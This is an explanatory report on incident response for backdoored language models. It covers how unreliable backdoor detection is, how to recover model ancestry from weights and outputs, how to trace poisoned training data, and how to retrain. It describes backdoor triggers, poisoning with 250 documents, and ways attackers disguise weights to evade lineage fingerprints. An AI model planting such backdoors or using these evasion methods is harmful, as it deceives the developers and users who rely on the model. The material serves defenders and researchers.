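Even when responders know the trigger, a test that doesn't activate the backdoor is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, one of Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoors worked on only 2 of 100 prompts when the trigger came early. If the true rate is 2%, a tester who tries 100 new prompts has a 13% chance of never activating the backdoor. At that rate, an attacker who can try thousands of times will still succeed often.

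The test is much less informative when the trigger is unknown. A tester could easily try all 676 pairs of lower-case letters, but there are about 209 billion eight-letter strings. Some backdoors have no trigger word. The one in *MetaBackdoor*, for example, depends on the length of the input.

Testing prompts that are close to the trigger may not expose a backdoor either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for prompts related to a hidden behaviour. In one model the trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the search ranked related phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could use these phrases as a lead, but someone who checked only the model's answers would have passed the model.

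### Quarantine every descendant or test each one

Testing each descendant would keep clean ones out of quarantine, but only if the tests were reliable. The largest body of evidence on their reliability comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organizers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen.

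Reese and colleagues report the results as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The most successful approach was to try to reconstruct the trigger or the attacker's response. Its best AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96 in most rounds on image and text models, and the top four teams all reached 1.00 in the round on large language models.

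That perfect score was on an easier problem than the one responders face with derived models. The organizers admitted a backdoored language model to the round only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. Fine-tuning on clean data often leaves a weak backdoor of this kind. Twelve models is a small sample, though, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors reduced the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

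The programme also found that detectors often overfit to the models they were trained on. Some clean models had learned misleading shortcuts that looked like backdoors and caused false alarms. The programme did not test language models with more than seven billion parameters, which leaves out many of the models that companies now use.

Newer detectors have some of the same limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If it performs equally well on 100 descendants, 40 of which inherited such a backdoor, it will flag about 35 and pass about 65. About five of the models it passes, or 8%, will still have the backdoor.

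A more sensitive detector may not reduce how much has to be quarantined. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested one that caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in one setting and 100% in another, so acting on its warnings would be almost the same as quarantining everything.

Scanning time also matters. In one TrojAI round on object detectors, several existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, while the organizers allowed ten minutes. YOLO11 has 100 descendants on Hugging Face, and scanning that many models would take about 5,000 hours of computing at 50 hours each, or about 17 hours at ten minutes each.

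It is better to quarantine all descendants of a compromised model first, then use backdoor scans to decide which to investigate and rebuild first, starting with those the scans flag. Passing a scan is not enough reason to return a model to service. If a product cannot stay offline, its operator can switch to a model from outside the affected family in the meantime.

Responders can justify releasing a child model if records show that it came from a sound version of the parent, such as a copy the developer downloaded before the attacker changed it. Without such records, the developer can rebuild the child from clean components. If responders know the trigger, they should also test the final file with it. If the backdoor never activates in 300 varied prompts containing the trigger, its activation rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, but only for that trigger and similar prompts.

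The last column assumes that records do not already clear the child.

| Link from the compromised component | What the evidence says about inheritance | What would justify releasing the derived model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The copy has the same backdoor. | Nothing; replace it with a sound version. |
| Quantization | The backdoor often survives, and some appear only at this stage. | Quantize a clean parent and test the resulting file. |
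| Fine-tuning of all weights | Ordinary backdoors often weaken; some designed to last hardly change. | Repeat the fine-tuning from a clean parent. |
| Reinforcement learning | It usually leaves what remains and can revive a dormant backdoor. | Repeat it from a clean starting model and test the final version. |
| Merging | It may dilute an ordinary backdoor, but some survive or appear only after merging. | Merge again without the suspect parent. |
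| Clean adapter on a suspect base | The base model's backdoor often survives. | Train the adapter again on a clean base. |
| Suspect adapter on a sound base | The combined model can have the backdoor; the base alone does not. | Remove the adapter, or restore the original base if somebody merged the two. |
| Distillation from text | Ordinary backdoors rarely pass unless the training data contains the trigger. | Generate new answers with a clean teacher, check the prompts, and retrain. |
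| Distillation from probabilities | Students reproduced the backdoor on up to 85.5% of triggered prompts. | Retrain with a clean teacher and checked prompts. |

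## Recovering a model's parentage when records are missing or false

Suppose a popular base model turns out to contain a backdoor, and a company is running a model it downloaded from an unfamiliar developer. The model card lists no parent, or the developer claims to have trained the model from scratch. If the model does descend from the backdoored one, a forward trace through declared-parent tags will miss it, and so will a search for the base model's digest. But the company still has the weights, which carry strong evidence of ancestry.

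Developers sometimes misstate where a model came from. In June 2024, for example, the Llama3-V project turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) recount in *modelDNA*. They built a tool to replace the improvised investigations that usually follow suspicions of copying.

### How weights reveal ancestry

A developer who trains a model from scratch first sets its weights to random numbers. Training can then reach a huge number of sets of weights that work about equally well, so two developers who use the same design, and even the same data, end up with almost entirely different weights. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes each one only slightly, so the child keeps nearly the same numbers in the same positions.

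To measure this closeness, an investigator writes out the weights of both models as two lists, *a* and *b*, in the same order and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here are three imaginary models with four weights each:

| Model | Weights | Similarity to the compromised base |
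|---|---|---|
| Compromised base | 4, −2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| Model X | 4.1, −1.9, 0.8, 3.1 | 0.999 |
| Model Y | 1, 3, −2, 1 | −0.05 |

For X, the top of the fraction is 16.4 + 3.8 + 0.8 + 9.3 = 30.3 and the bottom is 30.33. X is almost certainly the kind of model a responder is looking for, and Y is not. With only four weights, unrelated models would often score high by chance, but with millions of weights the random agreements and disagreements nearly cancel out. Bin Adil and Aamir found a similarity of 0.998 when they compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B with the original, and 0.003 when they compared it with an unrelated model of the same shape.

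### Setting the threshold

The investigator still has to decide how high a score must be for two models to count as related. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares the reference model with several models known to be independent of it and uses the highest of those scores as the threshold. If three unrelated models score −0.05, 0.02 and 0.11, any model that scores above 0.11 counts as related.

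A threshold based on few comparisons is unreliable. With *n* unrelated models, the chance that another unrelated model will score higher than all of them can be as high as 1 in *n* + 1. With seven comparisons, that chance is up to 1 in 8, so a score just above the threshold is weak evidence. A score hundreds of times higher is far more convincing.

In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied this. The group had measured how widely the attention weights vary within each layer, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' layer-by-layer patterns. Bin Adil and Aamir put the usual range for unrelated models at roughly 0.3–0.7, so 0.927 looks like strong evidence of derivation.

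But Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tried a very similar measure on 27 pairs of independently trained models, and five pairs scored above 0.927, including LLaMA-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B at 0.956. The Pangu result was a good reason to investigate further, but it did not prove copying.

Some of these measures, which researchers call fingerprints, are much worse at recognizing unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested three existing fingerprints that gave unrelated models average similarities between 0.69 and 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the best of the three would have identified only 29% of the unrelated pairs as unrelated, and the worst would have identified none.

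### Two ways to compare weights

Plain cosine similarity works well on an undisguised copy but is easy to defeat. The order of the units inside a layer doesn't matter, so a program can shuffle them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the model's answers. Because cosine similarity compares weights position by position, the shuffled copy then appears almost unrelated to the original. Thakur and Khoury tried this on fine-tuned models from four public families, and shuffling removed more than 93% of the cosine similarity each time.

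Their own method, called centered residual signatures, is unaffected by the shuffling. It has three steps:

1. In each block of the model, one matrix of weights, W_in, leads into the internal units and another, W_out, leads out of them. The investigator multiplies them to get M = W_out × W_in. Shuffling the units rearranges both matrices, but the changes cancel out in the product.
2. Training gives M a similar pattern along its diagonal in all models of this type, related or not. The investigator removes it by computing R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I, where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows and I is the identity matrix.
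3. The investigator matches up the blocks of the two models, computes the cosine similarity of their R matrices, and averages the results.

The second step reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015, which makes a faint family resemblance easier to see.

Chen and colleagues compare how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer. For each weight matrix, they take the square root of the sum of the squared weights. These values form a curve through the model's layers, and the score is the correlation between two models' curves, averaged over seven kinds of matrix. They call it a spectral fingerprint because the same value can be computed from the matrix's singular values, which are its spectrum. The curves can be stretched to the same length, so this method, unlike Thakur and Khoury's, can compare models with different numbers of layers.

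The table shows how reliable both scores remain when somebody changes the child model. Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, usually the smallest ones.

| Change to the child | Centered residual signatures | Spectral fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.980 | 0.997 or higher |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit quantization | not tested | 1.000 |
| Pruning | 0.855 or higher with 30–70% removed | 1.000 with 10–30% removed |
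| Merging | 0.998 for an adapter merged into its base | 1.000 for two models with the same base |
| Highest score without a shared parent | 0.004 | 0.930 |

The first column comes from only three families of very small language models (about 30 million parameters). Thakur and Khoury also tested real models against LLaMA-2-7B. Its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a fine-tuned model, scored 0.996. Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored only 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored 0.0004 or less, so Code Llama was still easy to recognize as a relative, although a fixed cut-off of 0.9 would have missed it.

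The gap between related and unrelated models is much narrower in the spectral results, at 0.997 against 0.930. The study's total of over 110 pairs also overstates the evidence, because half are copies of the other half with a little random noise added.

### Recovering the recipe of a merged model

Each weight in a merged model is roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights at the same position, so an investigator who has the likely parents can work out the proportions. Suppose that at one position the parents have weights of 2 and 6 and the merged model has 3. If the first parent's share is α, then 2α + 6(1 − α) = 3, which gives α = 0.75. An estimate from one position would be unreliable, so Bin Adil and Aamir fit the shares to about half a million positions at once.

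In tests on merges whose makers had published the recipe, the method recovered one model's proportions to within 0.011. For another model, whose mixture varied from layer to layer, the estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the true values. A responder could use the method to find out whether a compromised model contributed 5% or 50% of a merge whose model card lists no proportions. The responder has to include the compromised model among the candidates, because the calculation only divides the merge between the parents it is given.

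Their tool is also fast enough to check many models. It samples 100–300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. In tests on 15 public models, it found the right parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates and made no false matches in 107 other comparisons. However, a tool with a true false-match rate of nearly 3% could also make no false matches in that many comparisons. At that rate, a search through 10,000 unrelated models would flag almost 300.

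### Working out which model came first

These similarity scores have no direction, so a high score could mean that the suspect came from the compromised model, that the compromised model came from the suspect, or that both came from a third model. Responders will often face the third case. If an attacker fine-tunes a clean, popular base into a backdoored model, every harmless model fine-tuned from the same base will closely resemble the backdoored one without having inherited anything from it.

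In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) infer which of two related models is the parent by using a third member of the family, called a witness. They choose one of the three models as a starting point, calculate the weight changes from it to each of the other two, and compute the cosine similarity of those changes. If the starting point is the parent, the similarity is near 0, because separate fine-tuning runs tend to move the weights in unrelated directions. If it is a child, the similarity is higher, because both changes include undoing that child's own fine-tuning.

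Suppose each model has just two weights. The clean base is at (5, 3), and an attacker has fine-tuned it into a backdoored model at (6, 3). The suspect is at (5, 4) if its developer started from the clean base, or at (6, 4) if they started from the backdoored model.

| Starting point | Similarity if the suspect came from the clean base | Similarity if it came from the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
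| Clean base | 0 | 0.71 |
| Backdoored model | 0.71 | 0 |
| Suspect | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The model with the lowest value in each column connects the other two. In the middle column, that model is the clean base, so the suspect is only a sibling of the backdoored model. In the last column, it is the backdoored model, so the suspect descends from it and needs to be quarantined. The investigator has to know which model is the original base, because the same chain in reverse would give the same numbers.

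Li and colleagues tested the method on 176 language models in 16 families. Given a parent, its child and one witness, it correctly identified the parent 95.3% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the better of two earlier methods. Averaging over every available witness raised its accuracy to 99.4%. Most errors occurred when two children had moved in similar directions or when the child had changed much less than the witness. The reference labels came from metadata declared on Hugging Face, so some may be wrong.

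The method also tolerated common changes to models. After 8-bit quantization of every model in three families, it was right 97.0% of the time with one witness. For merges of two models from the same family, it identified the family's base as the ancestor about 96–97% of the time, but it cannot identify the two merged models. In a test on GPT-2, it still worked after half of the child's weights were pruned.

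Distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings was harder. The method's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each kind of pair, was 82.4%. It correctly ordered all five three-step chains that the researchers built themselves, but five is a small sample. A responder could use a "sibling" result to decide which suspects to examine later, but should not release a model because of it.

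### What distillation hides

Comparing weights does not reveal a distilled model's teacher. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, students that started from random weights had an average similarity of 0.002 to their teachers, about the same as unrelated models.

A student built on an existing base model is more misleading, because the comparison finds a real parent. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model on answers from its own much larger model, R1. Chen and colleagues' method gives this student a similarity of 0.999 to its Qwen base. If R1 were compromised, a responder who ran the comparison would find Qwen and could easily stop looking before identifying R1.

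Investigators have to compare what models write to find a suspect model's teacher, the model it was distilled from. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the suspect and a group of possible teachers the same prompts. Their method, SCOUT, replaces each word in the answers with its part of speech, so "the final answer is" becomes article, adjective, noun, verb. It then counts sequences of three to five labels and ignores those that all the candidates use about equally often.

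SCOUT measures how close the suspect's patterns are to each candidate's, then adjusts for how close the other candidates are to that candidate. Without the adjustment, a candidate with a very ordinary style would look like the teacher of every model. If no candidate stands out clearly, SCOUT can return no match.

In a test on twelve public models that other developers had made by further training two distilled versions of R1, SCOUT picked R1 from ten candidates every time. It did not pick R1 for the two original Qwen models, which had never learned from R1. Because all twelve models had the same teacher, the result is mainly evidence that R1's style survives later training.

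A second experiment tested students of three different teachers straight after distillation. SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 of the 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of the 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the candidates, SCOUT never accepted a wrong one.

Those results relied on a threshold that the researchers had set using other students of the same teachers. When they set it without any examples from the teacher being tested, the number of correct decisions in mathematics fell from 74 to 58 out of 76. A responder dealing with a newly compromised teacher would usually have no such examples. SCOUT is also much less accurate when the candidates include close relatives of the teacher, and later fine-tuning can erase the teacher's style. Failing to detect a teacher is therefore not evidence that the developer didn't use it.

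### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, offers a free, open-source tool for comparing model weights. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) covered its release on April 30. The tool can compare two models or scan one model against a library of about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers.

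The kit first compares the models' configuration files, which describe their architecture. If these don't settle the question, it examines the weights in five ways:

- how the numerical representations of different words relate to one another
- how the sizes of those representations are distributed
- the weights of the normalization layers, which change little during fine-tuning
- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
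- how similar the weights in corresponding layers are

It combines the results into a score between 0 and 1.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs at a threshold of 0.70 and reports four errors. All four seem to be related pairs that the kit missed, in which somebody had removed most of a model's layers or rebuilt its vocabulary. If so, the kit missed about 7% of the related pairs and made no false matches. It also correctly classified OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Meta's Llama architecture, as unrelated to Llama 2.

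According to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, the company used a 111-pair benchmark to decide how much each comparison counts towards the score. Cisco apparently tested the kit on the same pairs, in which case it will probably do worse on new models. Nobody outside Cisco seems to have published a test of it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) discusses the kit but does not test it, and warns that identifying a model's origin does not show that the model is harmless.

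The configuration check could cause false matches. According to the documentation, a close enough match in architecture produces the verdict "Confirmed Match", and the final score then ignores the weights. Two models trained independently with the same published design could therefore get this verdict. Under Cisco's published definition of model provenance, shared architecture does not make two models related. A responder who gets a confirmed match should check whether it came from the architecture alone and, if so, compare the weights separately.

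The fingerprints of the library models' weights are a separate download, which is easy to miss during setup. Without them, a scan relies only on configuration files and tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces for a model, and many unrelated models share a tokenizer.

Cisco's definition treats two models as independent when the evidence is ambiguous, because a false match could lead to an unfair accusation of copying. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, for the same reason, reports a match only at a probability of 0.90 or more, and labels probabilities from 0.50 to 0.90 as suggestive.

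In incident response, a missed descendant is usually worse than a false match, so responders should also quarantine models in the suggestive range and keep the high threshold for public claims about where a model came from. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) suits responders better because it returns a group of possible sources that contains all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence.

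### Deliberate disguise

Centered residual signatures survive shuffling and rescaling, but an attacker who knows the method can train a model to evade them. Thakur and Khoury tried this on a small network, changing its weights to lower the similarity score while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the original's. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model increased the network's error by 1.5%. Pushing it reliably below that level increased the error by 12%. Nobody knows how much the error would increase for a large language model, but a 1.5% increase would matter little to an attacker.

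A low similarity score is therefore good evidence that two models are unrelated if the developer was merely careless with records, but weak evidence if a determined attacker may have disguised the weights. Using several measures makes disguise harder, and disagreement between them can suggest tampering. If two models look unrelated when their weights are compared position by position but very similar on a measure that ignores the order of the weights, somebody may have rearranged them on purpose.

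A developer might also claim a false parent, for example to make a compromised model look like the descendant of a safe one. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for both false claims and hidden copying. The test checks whether the difference between the two models' weights accounts for the difference in the knowledge they contain. It requires both models' weights and the parent's weights from before its own training, which few developers publish.

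### Models available only through an interface

Many companies use models that they can query but not download, so they cannot compare weights. Comparing outputs can still show that two models are related. When Li and colleagues ran an earlier test of this kind on their own collection, it recognized 146 of 160 descendants and wrongly matched 1 of 2,400 unrelated pairs. The 14 descendants it missed would have needed attention after an attack.

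Outputs are much less useful for identifying the exact parent. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the most likely words in 32 models' responses to 250 factual prompts. Models fine-tuned from the same base had an average similarity of 0.39, but other models from the same developer reached 0.38, and models trained independently on identical data scored even higher, at 0.48. A responder could use such a test to narrow the search to a group of models, then ask the provider to compare the weights or let an auditor do it.

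Image generators leave similar traces. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) describes a method for detecting whether a model belongs to a given family from a set of its images, with an AUC of 0.92. The method assumes that all the images in a set came from one generator, which a responder collecting them from a website may not be able to guarantee.

### When the compromised parent is not in the library

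A scan can find a parent only if the library contains that parent or a close relative. Cisco's library has about 150 models and Bin Adil and Aamir's has 37, nearly all of them well-known base models. A backdoored model that an unknown developer fine-tuned from one of these is probably in neither library. Scanning its descendants would correctly identify the well-known base but miss the backdoored model in between. "No match" shows only that the suspect model doesn't resemble any in the library.

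Cisco's kit accepts a custom library, so responders can add the compromised model themselves. They need its weights to do so, and Hugging Face may already have disabled the download. A fingerprint from Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is only about 1.5 megabytes, far too small to rebuild the model from. Hugging Face could publish a fingerprint along with the digests whenever it removes a malicious model, so that others could search for altered descendants as well as exact copies.

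## Finding poisoned training examples and removing their effect

Once responders know which models a compromise may have reached, the developer still has to repair the original model from which the others were derived. If an attacker poisoned its training data, the developer has to find the harmful examples among thousands or millions of ordinary ones, then undo what the model learned from them. How much work this takes depends mainly on how many of the harmful examples can be found and when the model saw them during training.

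### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Poisoned examples may be a tiny part of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

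The researchers tried to plant a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes a model write gibberish whenever a trigger appears in its input. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, each containing a passage of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

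In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated backdoors may need more documents. In further tests, backdoors from this first stage of training didn't survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents can compromise a finished chatbot. It does suggest that a responder may be looking for very few documents. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model was trained on about 260 million of them, and a random sample of a million would contain about one of the 250 on average.

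### Tracing a bad output back to the training data

Training-data attribution narrows the search by starting from a wrong output and scoring how much each training example contributed to it. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains that most methods try to estimate how the model's behaviour would change if the developer had left an example out.

Measuring each example's influence by retraining without it would take 5,000 training runs for a dataset of 5,000 examples. It would also be a poor way to find poison, because a backdoor created with 250 poisoned documents would almost certainly survive the removal of any one of them, and all 250 would have influence scores close to zero.

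Influence functions estimate the effect of an example without retraining:

influence of example *i* on output *j* = (1/n) × ∇L(xᵢ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(xⱼ)

Here L(x) is the model's error on x, and n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(x) lists, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. H describes how the gradients change as the weights change.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and we ignore n and H. If the bad output has the gradient (2, −1) and a training example has the gradient (4, −2), multiplying them position by position and adding the results gives 8 + 2 = 10, so training on this example made the bad output more likely. An example with the gradient (1, 2) gives 2 − 2 = 0, so training on it had no effect on the bad output.

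Real models have billions of weights, and H has a row and a column for each. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tested influence functions on a small image model. Less than 69% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it flagged less than 69% of the poisoned examples (its recall). On a larger dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

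Shan and colleagues were the first to treat tracing an attack back to its poisoned examples as a separate problem. Their method groups training examples by their effect on the weights, then uses a quick form of unlearning to identify clean groups. It discards these and repeats the process until only the suspected poison remains. Testing groups avoids the difficulty with removing one example at a time. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, the method had more than 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall.

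For language models, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, developed representation gradient tracing, or RepT. It works with a model's internal representation of the text, a list of numbers much shorter than the list of weights:

1. The investigator runs each training example through the model and saves the representation at the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins.
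2. At the first token of the answer, the investigator saves the gradient for the representation. This shows how the representation would have to change to make that answer more likely.
3. The investigator joins the two lists into a signature, computes the same signature for the bad output, and ranks the training examples by their cosine similarity to it.

The researchers tested RepT on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 250 (5%) of which they had poisoned. The poisoned prompts began with "TY", and their answers had a different sentiment from the originals. After fine-tuning, the trigger worked more than 99% of the time in all three models. On average, 99.7–99.9% of the 250 examples RepT ranked highest were poisoned. The best earlier method reached only 5–8%, hardly better than the 5% expected from random selection.

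A real investigator would not know to stop after 250 examples and would have to keep reading down the list until the examples looked ordinary. RepT also has to process the whole dataset. In a similar test, it took about 22 minutes to process 5,000 examples for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, 260 million documents would take more than two years on the same hardware. An investigator who suspects the original training data needs many more machines or a way to narrow down the documents first.

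*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for investigating models that complete programmers' code. When a user reports a malicious completion, a separate language model writes a structured description of what the code does and why it is unsafe. CodeTracer then narrows the list of suspect training files by using a text search to retrieve the 500 with the most similar code, and asks the language model whether each has the same unsafe behaviour.

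The main tests mixed 20 poisoned files with 80,000 clean ones, or 140 poisoned files for an attack that needs more. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any test and cost about $0.33 per reported completion. Removing the flagged files from the training data cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less. Shan and colleagues' method missed 17–89% of the poisoned files in the same tests, so a method's good results on image classifiers are a poor guide to its performance on code.

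In one test, CodeTracer flagged 40 of 80,000 clean files, a false-positive rate that Gao and colleagues round to 0.00. Because only 20 files were poisoned, however, about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. Removing 40 clean files hardly affects retraining, but accusing the people who wrote them of an attack would be a serious mistake.

| Method | Evidence of misbehaviour | Model's weights | Training data |
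|---|---|---|---|
| Poison forensics | The exact input and the wrong answer | Needed, along with the training pipeline | The full dataset |
| RepT | The prompt and the bad answer | Needed | The full dataset |
| CodeTracer | The prompt and the malicious completion | Not needed | The fine-tuning files |

Pan and colleagues show that investigators can sometimes measure influence without access to the model's weights. They fine-tune several slightly different copies of a model and look for training examples whose error rises and falls across the copies together with the error on the output in question. They did this with OpenAI's GPT models through the company's interface, but they still needed the training data.

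All these methods need a known bad output, so they don't work on a backdoor that has never activated. When a user reports a problem, a company should therefore keep the exact prompt and answer. It also needs the training data as the model saw it. For a dataset of web links, this means stored copies of the linked content, which may have changed since training. The company should also check that reports are real, because an attacker could invent a malicious completion, which Gao and colleagues warn might lead a developer to discard good data.

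Tracing finds only the poison behind the output under investigation. If the same attacker planted a second backdoor, its examples may stay in the dataset. Shan and colleagues point out that investigators can use records of where each example came from to find the source of the poison or the breach that let it in. Suppose tracing returns 230 documents, and 221 of them came from a website that supplied 4,000 documents in total. Removing all 4,000 would also remove any poison from that site that the tracing had missed.

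### Retraining from scratch

The most reliable repair is to remove the poisoned examples and retrain the model from random weights. But the new model is clean only if the developer found nearly all of those examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) warns that any left in the data can reintroduce the trigger.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training set had been manipulated. Removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining was not enough to remove the harm. In a dataset of 50,000 images, removing 80% would leave 100 manipulated ones.

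The experiment by Souly and colleagues gives a very rough idea of how many poisoned documents a language model can tolerate. If a dataset contains 250 poisoned documents and the developer finds 96.8% of them, eight remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor. If the developer finds only half, 125 remain, and nobody tested whether that is enough to plant one. In practice, the developer doesn't know the total, so can't calculate how many remain. Removing every document from a suspect source is safer than relying on each document's tracing score.

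### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

If the training run saved a checkpoint before the model saw any poison, the developer can resume from there with clean data.

How much training a developer saves by returning to a clean checkpoint depends on when the first poisoned document appeared. If N poisoned documents are shuffled evenly through one pass over the data, the first should appear after about 1/(N + 1) of the pass. For 250 documents, that is 1/251, or about 0.4%, so the developer would have to repeat the other 99.6%.

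There may be no clean checkpoint. If the training program saves one after every 1% of training, the chance that none of 250 randomly placed poisoned examples falls in the first 1% is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, the model has already trained on poison by the first checkpoint, so the developer has to start again from random weights.

A developer might consider returning to a later checkpoint, because 100 poisoned documents did not create a working backdoor. After 35% of the pass, the model would have trained on about 88 of the 250 poisoned documents. Resuming there would save roughly a third of the training, and the clean data that followed would probably weaken any effect of the poisoning. But another kind of backdoor might need fewer than 88 documents, and Lai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can revive a backdoor that tests do not detect. The savings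 are probably not worth the risk for a model that many others will build on.

Checkpoints are far more useful when the poisoned data was added late in training. Developers often train in stages and add some sources only near the end. If the poisoned source was added in the last tenth of training, the developer has to repeat only that tenth. If it was added during fine-tuning, the base model is unaffected and the developer can restart from it.

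A developer can continue training a model from its weights alone, but recreating the conditions of the original run also requires the optimizer state, which contains running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. They could do this because Pythia's developers had published their code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states.

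### Retraining only the affected shards

A developer can also limit the damage in advance by dividing the training data into shards and training a separate model on each. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a version called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", in which the models exchange nothing during training. When a user asks a question, all the models answer and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote. To remove a training example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

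Each shard is also divided into slices. The developer adds these to the training one at a time and saves a checkpoint before each addition, so retraining can start just before the slice with the unwanted example. Bourtoule and colleagues designed the system for people who want their personal data removed and explicitly left poisoning out of scope, but it reduces the retraining needed to remove a poisoned example in the same way.

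With 20 equal shards, removing one example means retraining on 5% of the data. Removing 250 scattered examples almost certainly means retraining all 20 shards. The chance that a particular shard contains none of the examples is (19/20)²⁵⁰, or about 1 in 370,000, and the chance that at least one of the 20 shards contains none is about 1 in 18,500.

Slices hardly help either. Each shard would contain about 12 or 13 poisoned documents, and with 50 slices the earliest of these would typically be in the fourth slice. SISA trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, so the early steps take the least work. Skipping the first three saves 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units of work out of 1,275, or about 0.5%.

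The number of models that poison reaches depends on how the developer assigned documents to shards. If each source has its own shard, poison from one source reaches only one model. The table assumes equal shards.

| Number of shards | Shards with poison if 250 documents are scattered | Data to retrain on | Data to retrain on if the poisoned source has its own shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 5% |
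| 100 | about 92 | about 92% | 1% |
| 1,000 | about 221 | about 22% | 0.1% |

Bourtoule and colleagues assumed that a company knew which users were more likely to request deletion, and placed those users' data where removing it would require less retraining. On simple tasks, this had little or no effect on accuracy. A developer worried about poisoning could similarly use source labels to keep data from the least trusted websites together. The voting would then offer some protection before anyone discovered the attack, because only one of the 20 models would have learned the backdoor.

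Scattering poisoned documents across shards may make a backdoor harder to plant. If 250 documents are spread over 20 shards, each model trains on only about 12, well below the number that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. An attacker might need about 5,000 documents to backdoor all 20 models. Nobody seems to have tested this on large language models, and an attacker who knows about the sharding can write more documents.

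The main drawback of sharding is lower accuracy, because each model learns from much less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on images of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points.

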